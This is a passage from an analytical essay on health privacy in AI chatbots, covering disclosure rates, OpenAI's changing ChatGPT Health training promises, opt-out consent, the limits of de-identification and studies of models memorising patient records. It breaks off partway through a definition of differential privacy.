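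Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 of the same conversations and found personal health information in about 21 per cent, counting any such information whatever the conversation's main topic. About two-thirds of it was mild, consisting of diet, exercise and sleep habits, or details like age or occupation that people gave as background to a health or fitness question. They rated 3.6 per cent of all conversations as high-risk, for example because the user named a hospital or mentioned a stigmatised condition. They found direct identifiers, such as patient record numbers, in 632 conversations.

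Roughly 4, 8 or 21 per cent of the conversations in the same logs are therefore about health, depending on the definition. A company that promised to keep "health conversations" out of training without defining the term could choose whichever definition suited it.

The true rates could be even higher, because the donors were crowdworkers willing to share their entire histories, and people with the most to hide presumably declined. Zaman and Hoque also analysed only what users typed, so they would not have counted an uploaded lab report.

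Health is also only part of what people confide. Zaman and Garimella checked 1.24 million donated messages for twenty kinds of personal information and found at least one kind in 34.5 per cent of them. Physical and mental health accounted for about 5 per cent of the messages containing personal information. Adding ethnicity, religion, politics and sex, which together with health roughly match the GDPR's special categories, raises the share to 14 per cent, or nearly 5 per cent of all messages. Remarks about mood and state of mind, which the researchers counted separately, were more than twice as common as the health messages.

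### Where in the product people type it

In January 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of users a separate health space inside ChatGPT, with stronger privacy commitments than ordinary chats. Users of a separate space know which rules apply, as they do in a clinic, and nobody has to classify what they say. Christakis notes that ChatGPT suggested moving to the health space when someone asked a health question elsewhere.

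OpenAI reported in July that, among people with access to the dedicated space, more than 70 per cent of health conversations took place outside it. These early users had joined through a waiting list, so they were probably keener on the space than the average user would be. OpenAI attributes the result to health questions coming up during other tasks, such as looking for a recipe that avoids a food allergy. The donated logs fit this explanation, since people went on disclosing personal information at a fairly steady rate. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52 per cent of the messages with such information.

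In July, OpenAI changed which conversations it keeps out of training. It now excludes those that use connected data, meaning medical records or Apple Health readings that the user has linked, while other conversations follow the user's ordinary training setting. Suppose two people with diabetes ask for a dinner recipe. One lets ChatGPT check her linked records, and OpenAI promises not to train on the conversation. The other types "I have type 2 diabetes", and OpenAI may train on his conversation if his settings allow it, even though it has learned the same fact about him. The same applies to the woman with the lab report, because she uploaded it by hand and linked nothing.

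Christakis found that all five health products launched between January and March 2026 protected the records people connected more than the worries they typed. Christakis proposes a confidential mode for any sensitive conversation, starting with health and possibly extending to legal problems and personal crises. It would protect more kinds of sensitive information than a health space, but users would have to notice that a conversation had become sensitive and switch modes, and most of OpenAI's early users didn't switch.

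What people type in one place can also be saved in another. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved about 766 of the donors. It had saved more than 95 per cent of them without an explicit request. Some notes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting trait, such as a persistent cough. A boundary based on where someone typed a remark would also have to cover any note made from it.

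### Recipes, novels and other people's illnesses

HIPAA covers none of the conversations below if they take place on a consumer chatbot. The other two boundaries give different answers.

| Conversation | By content, as the CJEU reads the GDPR | By use of connected data, as OpenAI has done since July |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with diabetes asks for a recipe | Inside if she states or clearly implies her illness | Inside only if the chatbot consults her linked records |
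| A novelist drafts a chapter about addiction | Normally outside, because the character isn't a real person | Outside |
| A daughter asks about her mother's symptoms | Inside, as data about the mother | Outside, unless the chatbot also uses linked data |
| A wife mentions her husband's drinking | Probably inside, as data about him | Outside, unless the chatbot also uses linked data |
| A man describes a sexual problem | Inside, as data about health or sex life | Outside, unless the chatbot also uses linked data |
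| A man asks what to do after an arrest | Outside the special categories, though another GDPR rule covers criminal offences | Outside |

Fiction is harder for software to classify than for lawyers. Zaman and Garimella ran into a smaller version of this problem with riddles, where "I" is not the user. They also noted that a description of fear or detachment does not by itself establish a diagnosis. A writer whose character injects heroin reveals nothing about herself unless she adds that she is writing from experience, and a developer can't tell from the chapter alone whether she is. A developer that excludes the chapter from training by mistake loses one chapter of data, and the novelist may well prefer that.

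People often ask health questions on behalf of someone else. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, one in seven of those about symptoms and managing conditions concerned another person, often a child, an ageing parent or a partner. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that women asked about a dependent's health much more often than men did in three of the four countries they studied. In Nigeria, such questions made up 11 per cent of women's health conversations and 1 per cent of men's.

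OpenAI describes a San Francisco woman whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost part of her vision. ChatGPT warned that it could be a sign of a dangerous rise in blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the mother went to hospital. Nobody would want a rule that prevented that answer. Doctors do something similar when they record a mother's stroke in her daughter's notes and use it to care for the daughter. Training on such conversations is different, because even a perfect opt-in for users would not obtain consent from the person being discussed.

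*Lindenapotheke* strengthens the case for treating the husband's drinking as health data about him, because anyone who can identify his wife can identify him, and the relative mentioned in a pharmacy order is a close parallel. Users often disclose details about other people, including friends, colleagues and clients, according to *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an analysis of ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension.

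A rule confined to health would miss other sensitive facts, such as legal confidences. The special categories include sex life and sexual orientation, but not debt, divorce or a confession of theft. Yet someone who confesses to a theft may have more to lose than someone who mentions hay fever, which counts as health data. Sensitive facts often come up in routine tasks. Someone who wants to understand a letter from an immigration office pastes in the whole letter. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of real conversations with OpenAI's models, found identifying details in 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of code-editing requests. If a patient told a doctor about a theft during an appointment, it would normally be confidential along with everything else the patient said. A rule that covered only health data would therefore leave out much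 of what medical confidentiality protects.

### What software can detect

If sensitivity is defined by content, developers need software to detect it, because they cannot read billions of messages. Older tools look for identifiers such as names and phone numbers. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that these tools miss messages in which people describe their sexual preferences or drug use in detail without naming anyone.

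Language models can sort text by subject, and their labels mostly matched human judgement in two published checks. Zaman and Hoque checked their model's labels against the judgement of two human reviewers on 200 conversations and found 94 per cent correct. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's check, a model and a human each chose from twelve labels and agreed on 82 of 100 messages. Most of the disagreements were between similar kinds of health question, so the model would probably have done better if it only had to separate health from everything else.

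But both checks appear to have used only conversations that the model had labelled as health-related. They measure how often a label was right, not how many health conversations the model missed, and the missed ones matter more for training. Zaman and Hoque report that their prompt did not work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa, so a filter like theirs would protect an English speaker in Lagos better than a Hausa speaker in Kano. Their model was also inconsistent about memory notes, counting 41 per cent of them as health disclosures but rating 82 per cent as posing no privacy risk.

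Suppose a developer has a million conversations, 77,000 of them about health, and a detector that correctly classifies 94 per cent of both health and non-health conversations. The detector finds 72,380 of the health conversations and misses 4,620. It also wrongly flags 55,380 of the others, so more than four in ten of the conversations it flags are not about health.

False alarms do little harm in filtering training data. The developer loses about 13 per cent of its conversations, and fewer than half of those are excluded by mistake. Missing a sensitive conversation is more serious because training is hard to undo, so the developer should set the detector to flag anything doubtful and accept many more false alarms. Some sensitive conversations will still get through. If 5 per cent of ChatGPT's messages are sensitive and they total two billion a week, a detector that misses 1 per cent of them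 overlooks 20 million.

The consequences of errors change when the company uses the same detector for something else, so a single threshold won't work for every use. If a flag sends a conversation to a human reviewer, a false alarm exposes the novelist's draft to a stranger. If a flag interrupts the user with a warning, users will learn to ignore the warnings when false alarms are frequent.

A detector that reads one conversation at a time will also miss what only a person's history reveals. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model judge the safety of ChatGPT's health answers, first in isolation and then with what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. With that history, the model judged about one in four of the conversations it had rated safe to be unsafe for that user, and its ratings of fitness advice changed most. They measured the risk of bad advice rather than exposure, but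 the same problem affects privacy. A question about skipping meals looks trivial unless the developer also sees last month's conversation about an eating disorder. But combining the two to protect the user would mean building a health profile of her, which under the CJEU's reading is itself processing of health data.

Uploaded files are easier to handle because a developer could leave all of them out of training instead of trying to detect the sensitive ones. A lab report has a recognisable layout, but a photograph of a rash or a scanned letter may not.

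Leaving health conversations out of training makes it harder to fix risky answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's model rated ChatGPT's answers as high-risk in about one in five health conversations, most often when people asked about symptoms or existing conditions. To improve those answers, developers need to see how people describe their illnesses, and invented examples may not be enough. But the researchers obtained 15,555 health conversations by asking for them and paying the donors. A company with 300 million people asking health questions every week could recruit far more donors.

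## What chatbot companies promise and how consent is collected

Paying donors for their conversations requires asking them first, but the large chatbot companies generally train on what a consumer types unless the consumer finds a setting and turns it off. Several have promised stronger protection for health data, though OpenAI has rewritten its promise twice in 2026.

### What six companies' policies allowed in 2025

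*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90 per cent of the US chatbot market. The documents were each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and the sub-policies and help pages that a user could reach from it or from the chatbot. The researchers marked the passages on collection, training and retention by hand because they worried that a language model would invent findings.

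All six companies appeared to train on consumers' conversations by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose policies did not mention AI training or chat data. The researchers relied on a notice inside Nova, Amazon's chatbot, which told users that the company might review and keep what they submitted to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". They were more cautious in their summary table, where they marked Amazon's default as unspecified.

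Privacy policies show only what a company reserves the right to do. King and colleagues assume that a company that says it "may" train on some data does so unless it expressly rules that out. This is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but it doesn't prove that a particular kind of data was used to train a model.

The protection for the woman with the lab report would have depended on the company. Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files, so her report would have stayed out of training. Her typed remark about depression could have been used, although Microsoft was the only one of the six companies to describe first removing names, phone numbers and "sensitive personal data" from chats. Google reserved the right to train on uploaded files. King and colleagues list OpenAI in their text among the companies that may train on files, but mark it as unspecified in a table. ConductAtlas,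 which tracks companies' terms, summarises OpenAI's policy as allowing training on typed prompts, files, images, audio and video unless the user opts out.

Microsoft and OpenAI told users how to opt out, but the researchers found no clear way to do so at Meta. Some companies also trained on data from their other products. Microsoft listed data from its search engine, Bing, so a symptom the woman had looked up there might have ended up in the training data. Meta used posts, photos and captions, but not private messages.

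Businesses got better terms than consumers. OpenAI excluded organisations' data from training unless they opted in, and King and colleagues found that companies across the industry typically excluded enterprise customers' data. A firm could therefore paste in its invoices without thinking about training, while a consumer asking about her depression had to find a setting to opt out. Businesses can take their money elsewhere and have lawyers who read contracts, which probably explains the difference better than any view about whose data is more sensitive.

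### Defaults and retention since then

Anthropic was the exception until September 2025. It trained on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, only if the user explicitly opted in, which is close to what HIPAA requires for uses outside its exceptions. In August 2025 it announced that it would train by default and let users opt out. King and colleagues accounted for this change before publication, which is why they could write that all six companies now train by default.

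At Anthropic, a user's choice about training also determines how long the company keeps her conversations, which is 30 days if she opts out and five years if she doesn't. A user who is willing to help improve Claude but wants her messages about her marriage gone within a month has to delete them herself.

Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users could change this to three or 36 months. If a human reviewer had read a chat, Google disconnected it from the user's account and kept it for three years. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google and OpenAI warned users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Anyone who followed that warning literally could not ask about a lab report. The risk is real, since contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the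 reporters identified at least one person.

OpenAI's default had not changed by December 2026. *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026), a consumer guide, explains that the company can train on chats from personal plans unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) adds that users can also opt out through OpenAI's privacy portal, and that opting out does not apply to data OpenAI has already used. The same blog describes a September forum thread in which users complained that the setting had come back on after an app update or a change of plan. These are anecdotes, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs, but users who opt out should probably recheck the setting occasionally.

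Some of ChatGPT's other privacy features have no effect on training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced in October that users could lock a chat behind a PIN, which hides it from the ordinary chat history and search but leaves the user's training setting unchanged. A woman who locks a conversation about depression hides it from anyone who borrows her phone, but OpenAI may still train on it. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, but since August users have been able to save them, and a saved chat falls under the user's ordinary training setting. Someone who discusses her test results in a temporary chat and saves it for her next appointment could easily miss that change.

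### Five health products in ten weeks

Between January and March 2026 five companies launched health products that could draw on people's medical information, and most of them promised not to train on it. Christakis compared them as they stood on 22 March.

| Product | Launch in 2026 | Promise about training | Separate memory for health | How long the company keeps health data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
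| ChatGPT Health (OpenAI) | 7 January | No training | Yes | Not specified |
| Claude for Healthcare (Anthropic) | 11 January | No training | Not documented | Not specified |
| Health AI (Amazon) | 22 January for members of its One Medical clinics, March for others | Trains on "abstracted patterns" without identifying details | Unclear | Not specified |
| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | 12 March | No training | Health data kept apart, separate memory not documented | Not specified |
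| Perplexity Health | 19 March | No training | Yes | Looks up raw data when needed and does not store it permanently |

Christakis counts all five as having made a no-training commitment, but Amazon's belongs in a different category. Amazon gives the example that if several patients ask about interactions between medicines, it may use the pattern, without their names, to improve later answers. I put this commitment in a separate category because people outside the company can tell little about what an abstracted pattern contains.

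OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all made the promise while training on ordinary chats by default. They may have concluded that people expect more confidentiality for medical records than for recipes. They also had a commercial reason, because few people would link years of hospital records to a chatbot whose maker reserved the right to train on them. The promise came as part of a product for linking data, and Anthropic and Perplexity offered theirs only to paying subscribers. OpenAI included free users but excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so someone in Dublin who typed the same worries into ChatGPT got the ordinary settings. The other four products were available only in the United States.

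Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had no comparable health product for consumers. DeepSeek tells users in its privacy policy not to provide any health data, which protects the company more than its users.

None of the five companies used encryption that would stop the company itself from reading the data, so users had to trust each company to keep its promise and not change it. Christakis asked in March whether the promises would last once companies were no longer trying to win users' trust, and OpenAI's promise lasted until November.

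### How OpenAI's health promise changed

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026) described a separate space in which conversations were "not used to train our foundation models". By June, OpenAI had extended this promise to files and memories in the space, according to its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*. The promise therefore covered a lab report uploaded there, whether or not the user had linked any records. One answer on the page, about HIPAA, added "by default", which suggests that OpenAI may already have thought of the promise as a setting.

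The first big change came on 23 July, when OpenAI opened Health to US adults generally. Its promise not to train on users' data had applied to the Health space. It now applied to linked records and the conversations that used them, anywhere in ChatGPT and whatever the user's training setting. OpenAI also promised not to use those data to target advertisements. Reports uploaded by hand were no longer protected.

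At first ChatGPT asked permission before using linked data in a reply. On 14 September OpenAI ended that default for people making new connections. ChatGPT would use their data whenever it seemed relevant, and ask only before sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI explained that more than 70 per cent of Health users had already chosen to stop the prompts. By itself this was a change to primary use, making answers more convenient. The promise not to train still covered all the resulting conversations.

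That promise ended in November. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the help page that replaced the one from June, still contained the July promise on 3 November. OpenAI's revised *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, excludes from training only the data synced from linked accounts. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to those data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models. A copy of *Health in ChatGPT* from 30 November also has the new rule. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release notes from 19 November announced Health for Android phones, the desktop app and its always-on agents, known as dots, so many more people could link their data just as the promise narrowed.

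The notice gives one reason, that training on these conversations will "help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". It may well do so, since real questions about real records would teach a model to read them better. But this was equally true in January and July, when OpenAI promised not to train on these conversations, and the notice doesn't explain what changed.

| Period | Could OpenAI train on records she had linked? | On a chat that used them? | On a lab report she uploaded by hand? |
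|---|---|---|---|
| January to July, inside the Health space | No | No | No |
| 23 July to 19 November | No | No, whatever her setting | Yes, if her training setting was on |
| Since 19 November | No | Yes, if her training setting is on | Yes, if her training setting is on |

The two people with diabetes who asked for the same dinner recipe would now be treated the same way, because the ordinary training setting applies to both conversations. OpenAI made the rule more consistent by lowering the protection of the person who had linked her records.

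The remaining exclusion, for synced data, protects less than it seems to. Suppose the woman links her hospital account and asks how her cholesterol has changed, and ChatGPT replies with four dated results. OpenAI will not train on the hospital's file, but it may train on the conversation that refers to it, including that reply, if her setting is on. The notice doesn't mention removing the figures first. The same setting governs whether OpenAI trains on memories created from the conversation, such as a note that she is trying to lower her cholesterol.

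The September and November changes also interact. Someone who linked her records in December and changed no settings might ask ChatGPT for a restaurant. It could check her records for allergies without asking her, one of OpenAI's own examples of how Health helps, and recommend a place that avoids nuts. OpenAI could then train on the exchange. She would have agreed to link her records, but no screen would have asked her about training when her allergy entered the conversation.

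OpenAI's notice doesn't limit the new rule to chats that began after 19 November, so a user can't tell whether OpenAI might train on a conversation she had in August, when the company had promised not to do so whatever her setting. If it did, that would look much like the quiet, retroactive changes that Federal Trade Commission staff warned companies about in 2024. The notice is plain enough for anyone who reads it, but OpenAI commits only to publishing changes there, and says that it "may" also email or notify users about important ones.

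Chats from the first Health space remain in a folder called a Health Project, which, according to OpenAI, keeps the "segmented controls" of the original space. OpenAI gives the example that memories made in the project stay there, but doesn't say whether the January promise about training still covers these chats. People moved some of them into the original space because ChatGPT suggested it for extra protection.

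Critics had expected something like this. In July the privacy group EPIC circulated an article, *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), which warned that OpenAI could change its terms at any time. Glenn Cohen gave the same warning.

### Does a setting count as consent?

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Its recitals rule out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019, in a case about cookies, that a pre-ticked box is not consent. A training setting that is on by default has the same defect, because a user who never opens the menu has done nothing that could count as agreeing.

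The companies can answer that they aren't relying on consent. Every company in King and colleagues' sample that referred to the GDPR claimed a legitimate interest instead, which makes the opt-out setting a way for users to object. That argument may hold for recipes and spreadsheets, but it doesn't work for a user's lab report, which needs an exception under Article 9, most plausibly explicit consent.

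Washington's law raises the same difficulty in the United States. OpenAI accepts in its notice that some of what people provide in Health may be "Consumer Health Data" under the Washington and Nevada statutes. Under Washington's law, OpenAI would need a user's consent to train on that data unless the service the user requested depended on the training. OpenAI could argue that its users want a more capable health assistant. But ChatGPT answered questions about linked records from July to November without training on the conversations, so it would be hard to argue that the service needs the training.

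Even a user who opens the menu, reads the label and deliberately leaves the switch on has not given specific consent. At OpenAI, a single switch covers her conversations about holiday plans, code and depression, and since November also those about linked records. To share the first two and withhold the rest, she has to remember to use a temporary chat each time. Anthropic ties consent to training to five years of storage, although some people would agree to one and not the other.

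How well a user is informed depends largely on where she looks. King and colleagues had to read six OpenAI documents to work out the company's practices in 2025, and they found details in sub-policies that the main policies left out. They also object to the training setting's label, "Improve the model for everyone", which they say is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. That may be too harsh, since a better model does benefit other users. A more practical objection is that someone scanning the menu for "training" or "privacy" might miss the setting, because its label describes the benefit but not what OpenAI does with her messages.

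The settings do better on the requirement that consent be freely given. OpenAI answers the same questions whether or not the switch is on, and it doesn't charge users for opting out. In this respect it treats people better than Talkspace, which advises clients who dislike its data practices to stop using the service. Meta's users had less choice in 2025 if, as the researchers concluded, the company gave them no clear way to refuse.

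Defaults matter because most people leave them alone. King and colleagues expect few users to opt out unless a company prompts them or makes it very easy. They base this on general research into defaults and did not count how many chatbot users turn training off. In England, about one patient in eighteen had opted out after years of bad publicity. If chatbot users behave similarly, most conversations will be handled according to the default, and the users who opt out will be those who already knew about the setting.

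OpenAI's figure of 70 per cent gives a rough idea of how people respond when a company asks permission. Nearly all the Health users who accepted the prompts permanently were probably content for ChatGPT to read their records, and some may have been tired of clicking. But up to three in ten had not given blanket permission, even though they were asked only about using their data to answer their own questions. Fewer would presumably agree to training, which helps them much less directly. A company that asked and got a yes from half its users would have weaker data than one that treated silence as consent, but it would know that those users had agreed.

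The strongest argument for opt-out, which health systems also use, is that training only on volunteers could leave a model worse at understanding people who don't volunteer. If the people who refuse are older, sicker or more distrustful than the rest, a model may answer them less well. Microsoft told its users in 2025 that more varied conversations help Copilot serve different languages and regions. The European Health Data Space also relies on opt-out, but a public authority must approve each project first. A chatbot company that uses opt-out approves its own purpose and keeps the data. The European system relies less on the patient's silence as permission because the authority has already checked the request.

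Asking for consent properly would not be hard. According to Christakis, people who entered the first ChatGPT Health space saw a screen with "Accept" and "Decline" buttons of equal prominence. OpenAI could put the same two buttons under a question about training on health conversations, with training off until the user answers. The woman would get her lab report explained either way. Too many such questions would annoy people into accepting, so a company would do better to ask once about health than in every conversation.

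Some of the same companies have already used opt-in consent for training. Anthropic did so for all its consumers until September 2025. According to King and colleagues, Google trained on conversations with users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in.

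## What training does to de-identification and withdrawal

Medicine compensates for secondary use without consent partly by removing names from records, restricting access to them, checking what is released and letting patients object later. Chatbot companies offer some of the same protections, such as removing names before training or letting users delete their conversations. But these measures were designed for records, which people can edit, lock away or erase. Training spreads whatever the model keeps of a conversation across billions of weights, so nobody can simply find and delete it.

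### Two ways to de-identify a record

HIPAA stops applying to a record once a hospital has de-identified it, and eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out two ways to do that. One, known as Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and her relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs and every part of a date except the year. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a zip code only if more than 20,000 people share them, and it must put everyone aged 90 or over into a single group. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.

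The other method is expert determination. Someone with statistical training assesses how easily an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. If the risk is "very small", the expert documents the analysis and the hospital may treat the data as de-identified, perhaps with some dates left in.

Both methods suit tables. A hospital that wants to share 50,000 blood results can delete the columns for names and birth dates, and an expert can count how many patients share each combination of age, sex and region. Free text has no columns to delete or compare. A nurse might write that the patient's husband lost his council seat after the crash on the bypass. That sentence contains no name, number or date, but many people in the town could identify the patient from it. The last item on the checklist, any other "unique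 identifying number, characteristic, or code", ought to cover the council seat, but software that searches for names would leave it in.

Software can also miss names. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a model trained on one collection of clinical notes found 39 per cent of the names in nursing notes from another, while simple dictionary tools found 97 per cent. Even at 97 per cent, a collection containing a million names would still have 30,000 left in it. Such scores may also be too high. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers missed both by de-identification systems and by the "gold standards", the reference notes that researchers use to score them.

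An expert can't easily certify free text as de-identified, because the legal test depends on who will receive it. A hospital that sends notes to one university can name the recipient and consider what its staff might know. A company that trains a public chatbot would have to consider everyone who might use it, including a patient's former husband. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), which covers both methods, also predates the language models that can now guess personal details from ordinary prose.

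HIPAA doesn't cover most chatbot companies, so they don't have to meet either standard. Their promises to remove identifying details before training may therefore mean less than the same promises from a hospital.

### The hospital notes that kept their dates

The University of Chicago gave Google the records of every adult its hospital had treated between January 2010 and June 2016, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020) in *Dinerstein v. Google*. The published study described the data as de-identified, but the Chicago records included dates of service and free-text notes. A San Francisco hospital in the same study supplied neither.

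Dates are on the Safe Harbor list, so the hospital could not have relied on Safe Harbor. Its contract with Google called the records a "limited data set", which under HIPAA may include dates, towns and zip codes. A hospital can share such data for research, public health or its own operations, and the main protection is an agreement the recipient must sign not to identify or contact anyone.

Matt Dinerstein relied on these dates to claim that Google could identify patients. He said Google's location data from his phone could show which hospital buildings he had entered and when, and that Google could match his movements to the dated records. His complaint added that the university's associate chief research informatics officer had told a Google conference in 2017 that protecting notes meant changing some details, such as a patient's age, as well as blacking out others.

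The district judge thought a broken contract was enough to give him standing to sue, though she called it "a close call" and dismissed that claim on other grounds. The appeals court ruled that he lacked standing because none of his alleged injuries was sufficiently plausible, concrete or imminent, according to Justia's summary of *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). A chatbot user who suspected that a company had trained on her lab report would probably face the same obstacle in federal court, because she could rarely show that the model had revealed anything about her.

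The contract also defined the trained model as a set of numerical parameters, separate from the records, and let the university use it for internal, non-commercial research. If a model can reproduce some of the records, the restrictions on the records ought to apply to the model too. Google had at least signed a contract, but the millions of people who use a public chatbot have made no promise to the patients whose data trained it.

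### How often scrubbed notes lead back to a patient

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how well someone without phone data could match de-identified notes to patients. They took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients from NYU Langone, a large New York hospital, and removed the identifiers with a standard program. Then they trained a small language model, of a type introduced in 2018, to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note.

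The researchers then calculated the chance that an attacker would find the right person by searching a list of all the patients for people matching these guesses and picking one at random. With the most successful settings, the chance was 0.34 per cent, or about 1 in 290. An attacker who guessed the most common answers had a chance of about 1 in 11,000.

Few real attackers would have a complete patient list. But the test understated the risk in other ways, because it used an old, small model and ignored the jobs, hobbies and family stories that a person might search for on social media. The rate could be much higher for a determined attacker with a particular patient in mind, and close to zero for a stranger with no patient list.

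Jiang and colleagues also argue that no tool can solve the problem, because a diagnosis itself reveals something about the patient. They scored the model's guesses about a patient's borough on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the whole scrubbed note and 82.8 from the original note, so scrubbing had removed little of what it was using. But a borough alone doesn't identify a person, so the scores don't establish that common diagnoses do. The argument is stronger for rare diseases, which only a handful of people in a city may have.

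Chatbot conversations are probably harder to de-identify than hospital notes. Clinicians write in a clipped, repetitive style about a limited range of subjects, while people tell chatbots about their children, their bosses and their recent arguments.

### Why models memorise

Someone who wants to identify a patient from a de-identified note needs a copy of the note, but if a model has memorised it, access to the model may be enough.

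A model can predict the next word of a phrase such as "the patient denies chest pain" from the general pattern in thousands of notes, but it can predict an unusual surname or the exact figure on a lab report only if it retains something specific to that text. Because rare details are specific in this way, they are the most revealing things a model can memorise. A model usually retains little of a detail it sees once, and more with each repetition. Larger models can retain more of these details. Researchers first demonstrated this memorisation on ordinary web text, extracting names and contact details from early language models and later from a commercial chatbot.

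*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Yale, measured how model size affects memorization. The researchers gave medical models the first 50 tokens, or word fragments, of documents from the models' training data and looked for runs of at least 30 tokens that matched the original. On clinical guidelines, the Meditron model with 7 billion weights produced such runs 10.5 per cent of the time, and the version with 70 billion did so 21.8 per cent of the time. The general model that Meditron was built on did so 1.2 per cent of the time.

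Memorising clinical guidance, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol, is useful and harms nobody. Li and colleagues distinguish this from memorising boilerplate, which is harmless but useless, and from memorising the details of individual patients.

### What models trained on patient records reveal

The Yale team fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 real inpatient records without removing the identifiers. Training raised the share of correct first-choice diagnoses from 48.6 to 54.8 per cent. But when the researchers tested the model on its training records, its responses contained 3,192 identifiers that they could confirm in the original notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names were probably those of staff, since the paper's example is a doctor's signature.

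The team also read 200 responses that overlapped substantially with the originals. They found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, including histories of alcohol use, that are not on any standard list of identifiers. In a similar experiment with a related model, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Stopping early to reduce leakage would therefore have meant giving up some accuracy.

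These tests gave the model the opening of a patient's record, which few outsiders would have. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The researchers continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices. All the patients had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and a review board had waived the requirement for their consent. They then asked the model to write a note about a particular patient.

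| What the attacker knows | Average share of the generated note copied from the patient's own notes | Average score for sensitive diagnoses (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, clinician and practice | Far higher, with some copied text in 95.9% of notes | 0.74 |
| The same, plus the opening sections of the latest note | 85.6% | Broadly similar |

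The middle row describes what someone could learn from an appointment reminder on a kitchen table. With that information, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For HIV, it scored about 0.5 on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so it was drawing on what it had memorised. These scores cover only the notes in which the model mentioned the condition, about a third of them for abortion and HIV. When it disclosed either condition, it was almost always right, but the researchers had chosen a test group in which about half the patients had the diagnosis, which makes a correct answer more likely.

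Much of the copied text was harmless, since more than a third was standard wording such as lists of normal findings, and 45 per cent of the copied passages appeared in several patients' notes. But repetition within one patient's file was dangerous. Clinicians often paste old text into new notes, and 37.5 per cent of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

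A model trained on de-identified hospital records that consisted of medical codes, with no free text, revealed much less. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested it in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. Given only a patient's age, it did little better than chance at predicting infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness. It did better with the first 50 codes from the patient's record, but some of this was ordinary medical inference, such as predicting HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells. More worryingly, from the record of a 48-year-old with a history of falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of its runs, though nothing in the prompt suggested it.

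De-identification may well account for part of the difference between these two studies, because an attacker can't ask for a patient by name if the model never saw the name. But the studies also used different models, data and tests, so comparing them can't show how much.

The risk that a chatbot will reproduce a user's conversation depends heavily on how the company uses that conversation in training. The Stanford and MIT team passed about a billion tokens through the model three times, whereas general pretraining covers many trillions, and a single question is very unlikely to resurface after it. Fine-tuning on a few thousand health conversations is much closer to the experiments. People with chronic illnesses may also be at greater risk than a single transcript suggests, because they explain the same condition to the chatbot repeatedly, much as clinicians paste the same history into each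 note. After pretraining, companies also train chatbots to answer politely and refuse some requests. Ronaghi and colleagues didn't test this stage, but note that it could either suppress memorised text or make a model more likely to reproduce it.

### Limiting what one person can contribute

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person. Developers add randomness to the training so that the result would be nearly as likely without that person's data. Formally, a training procedure M is differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results,

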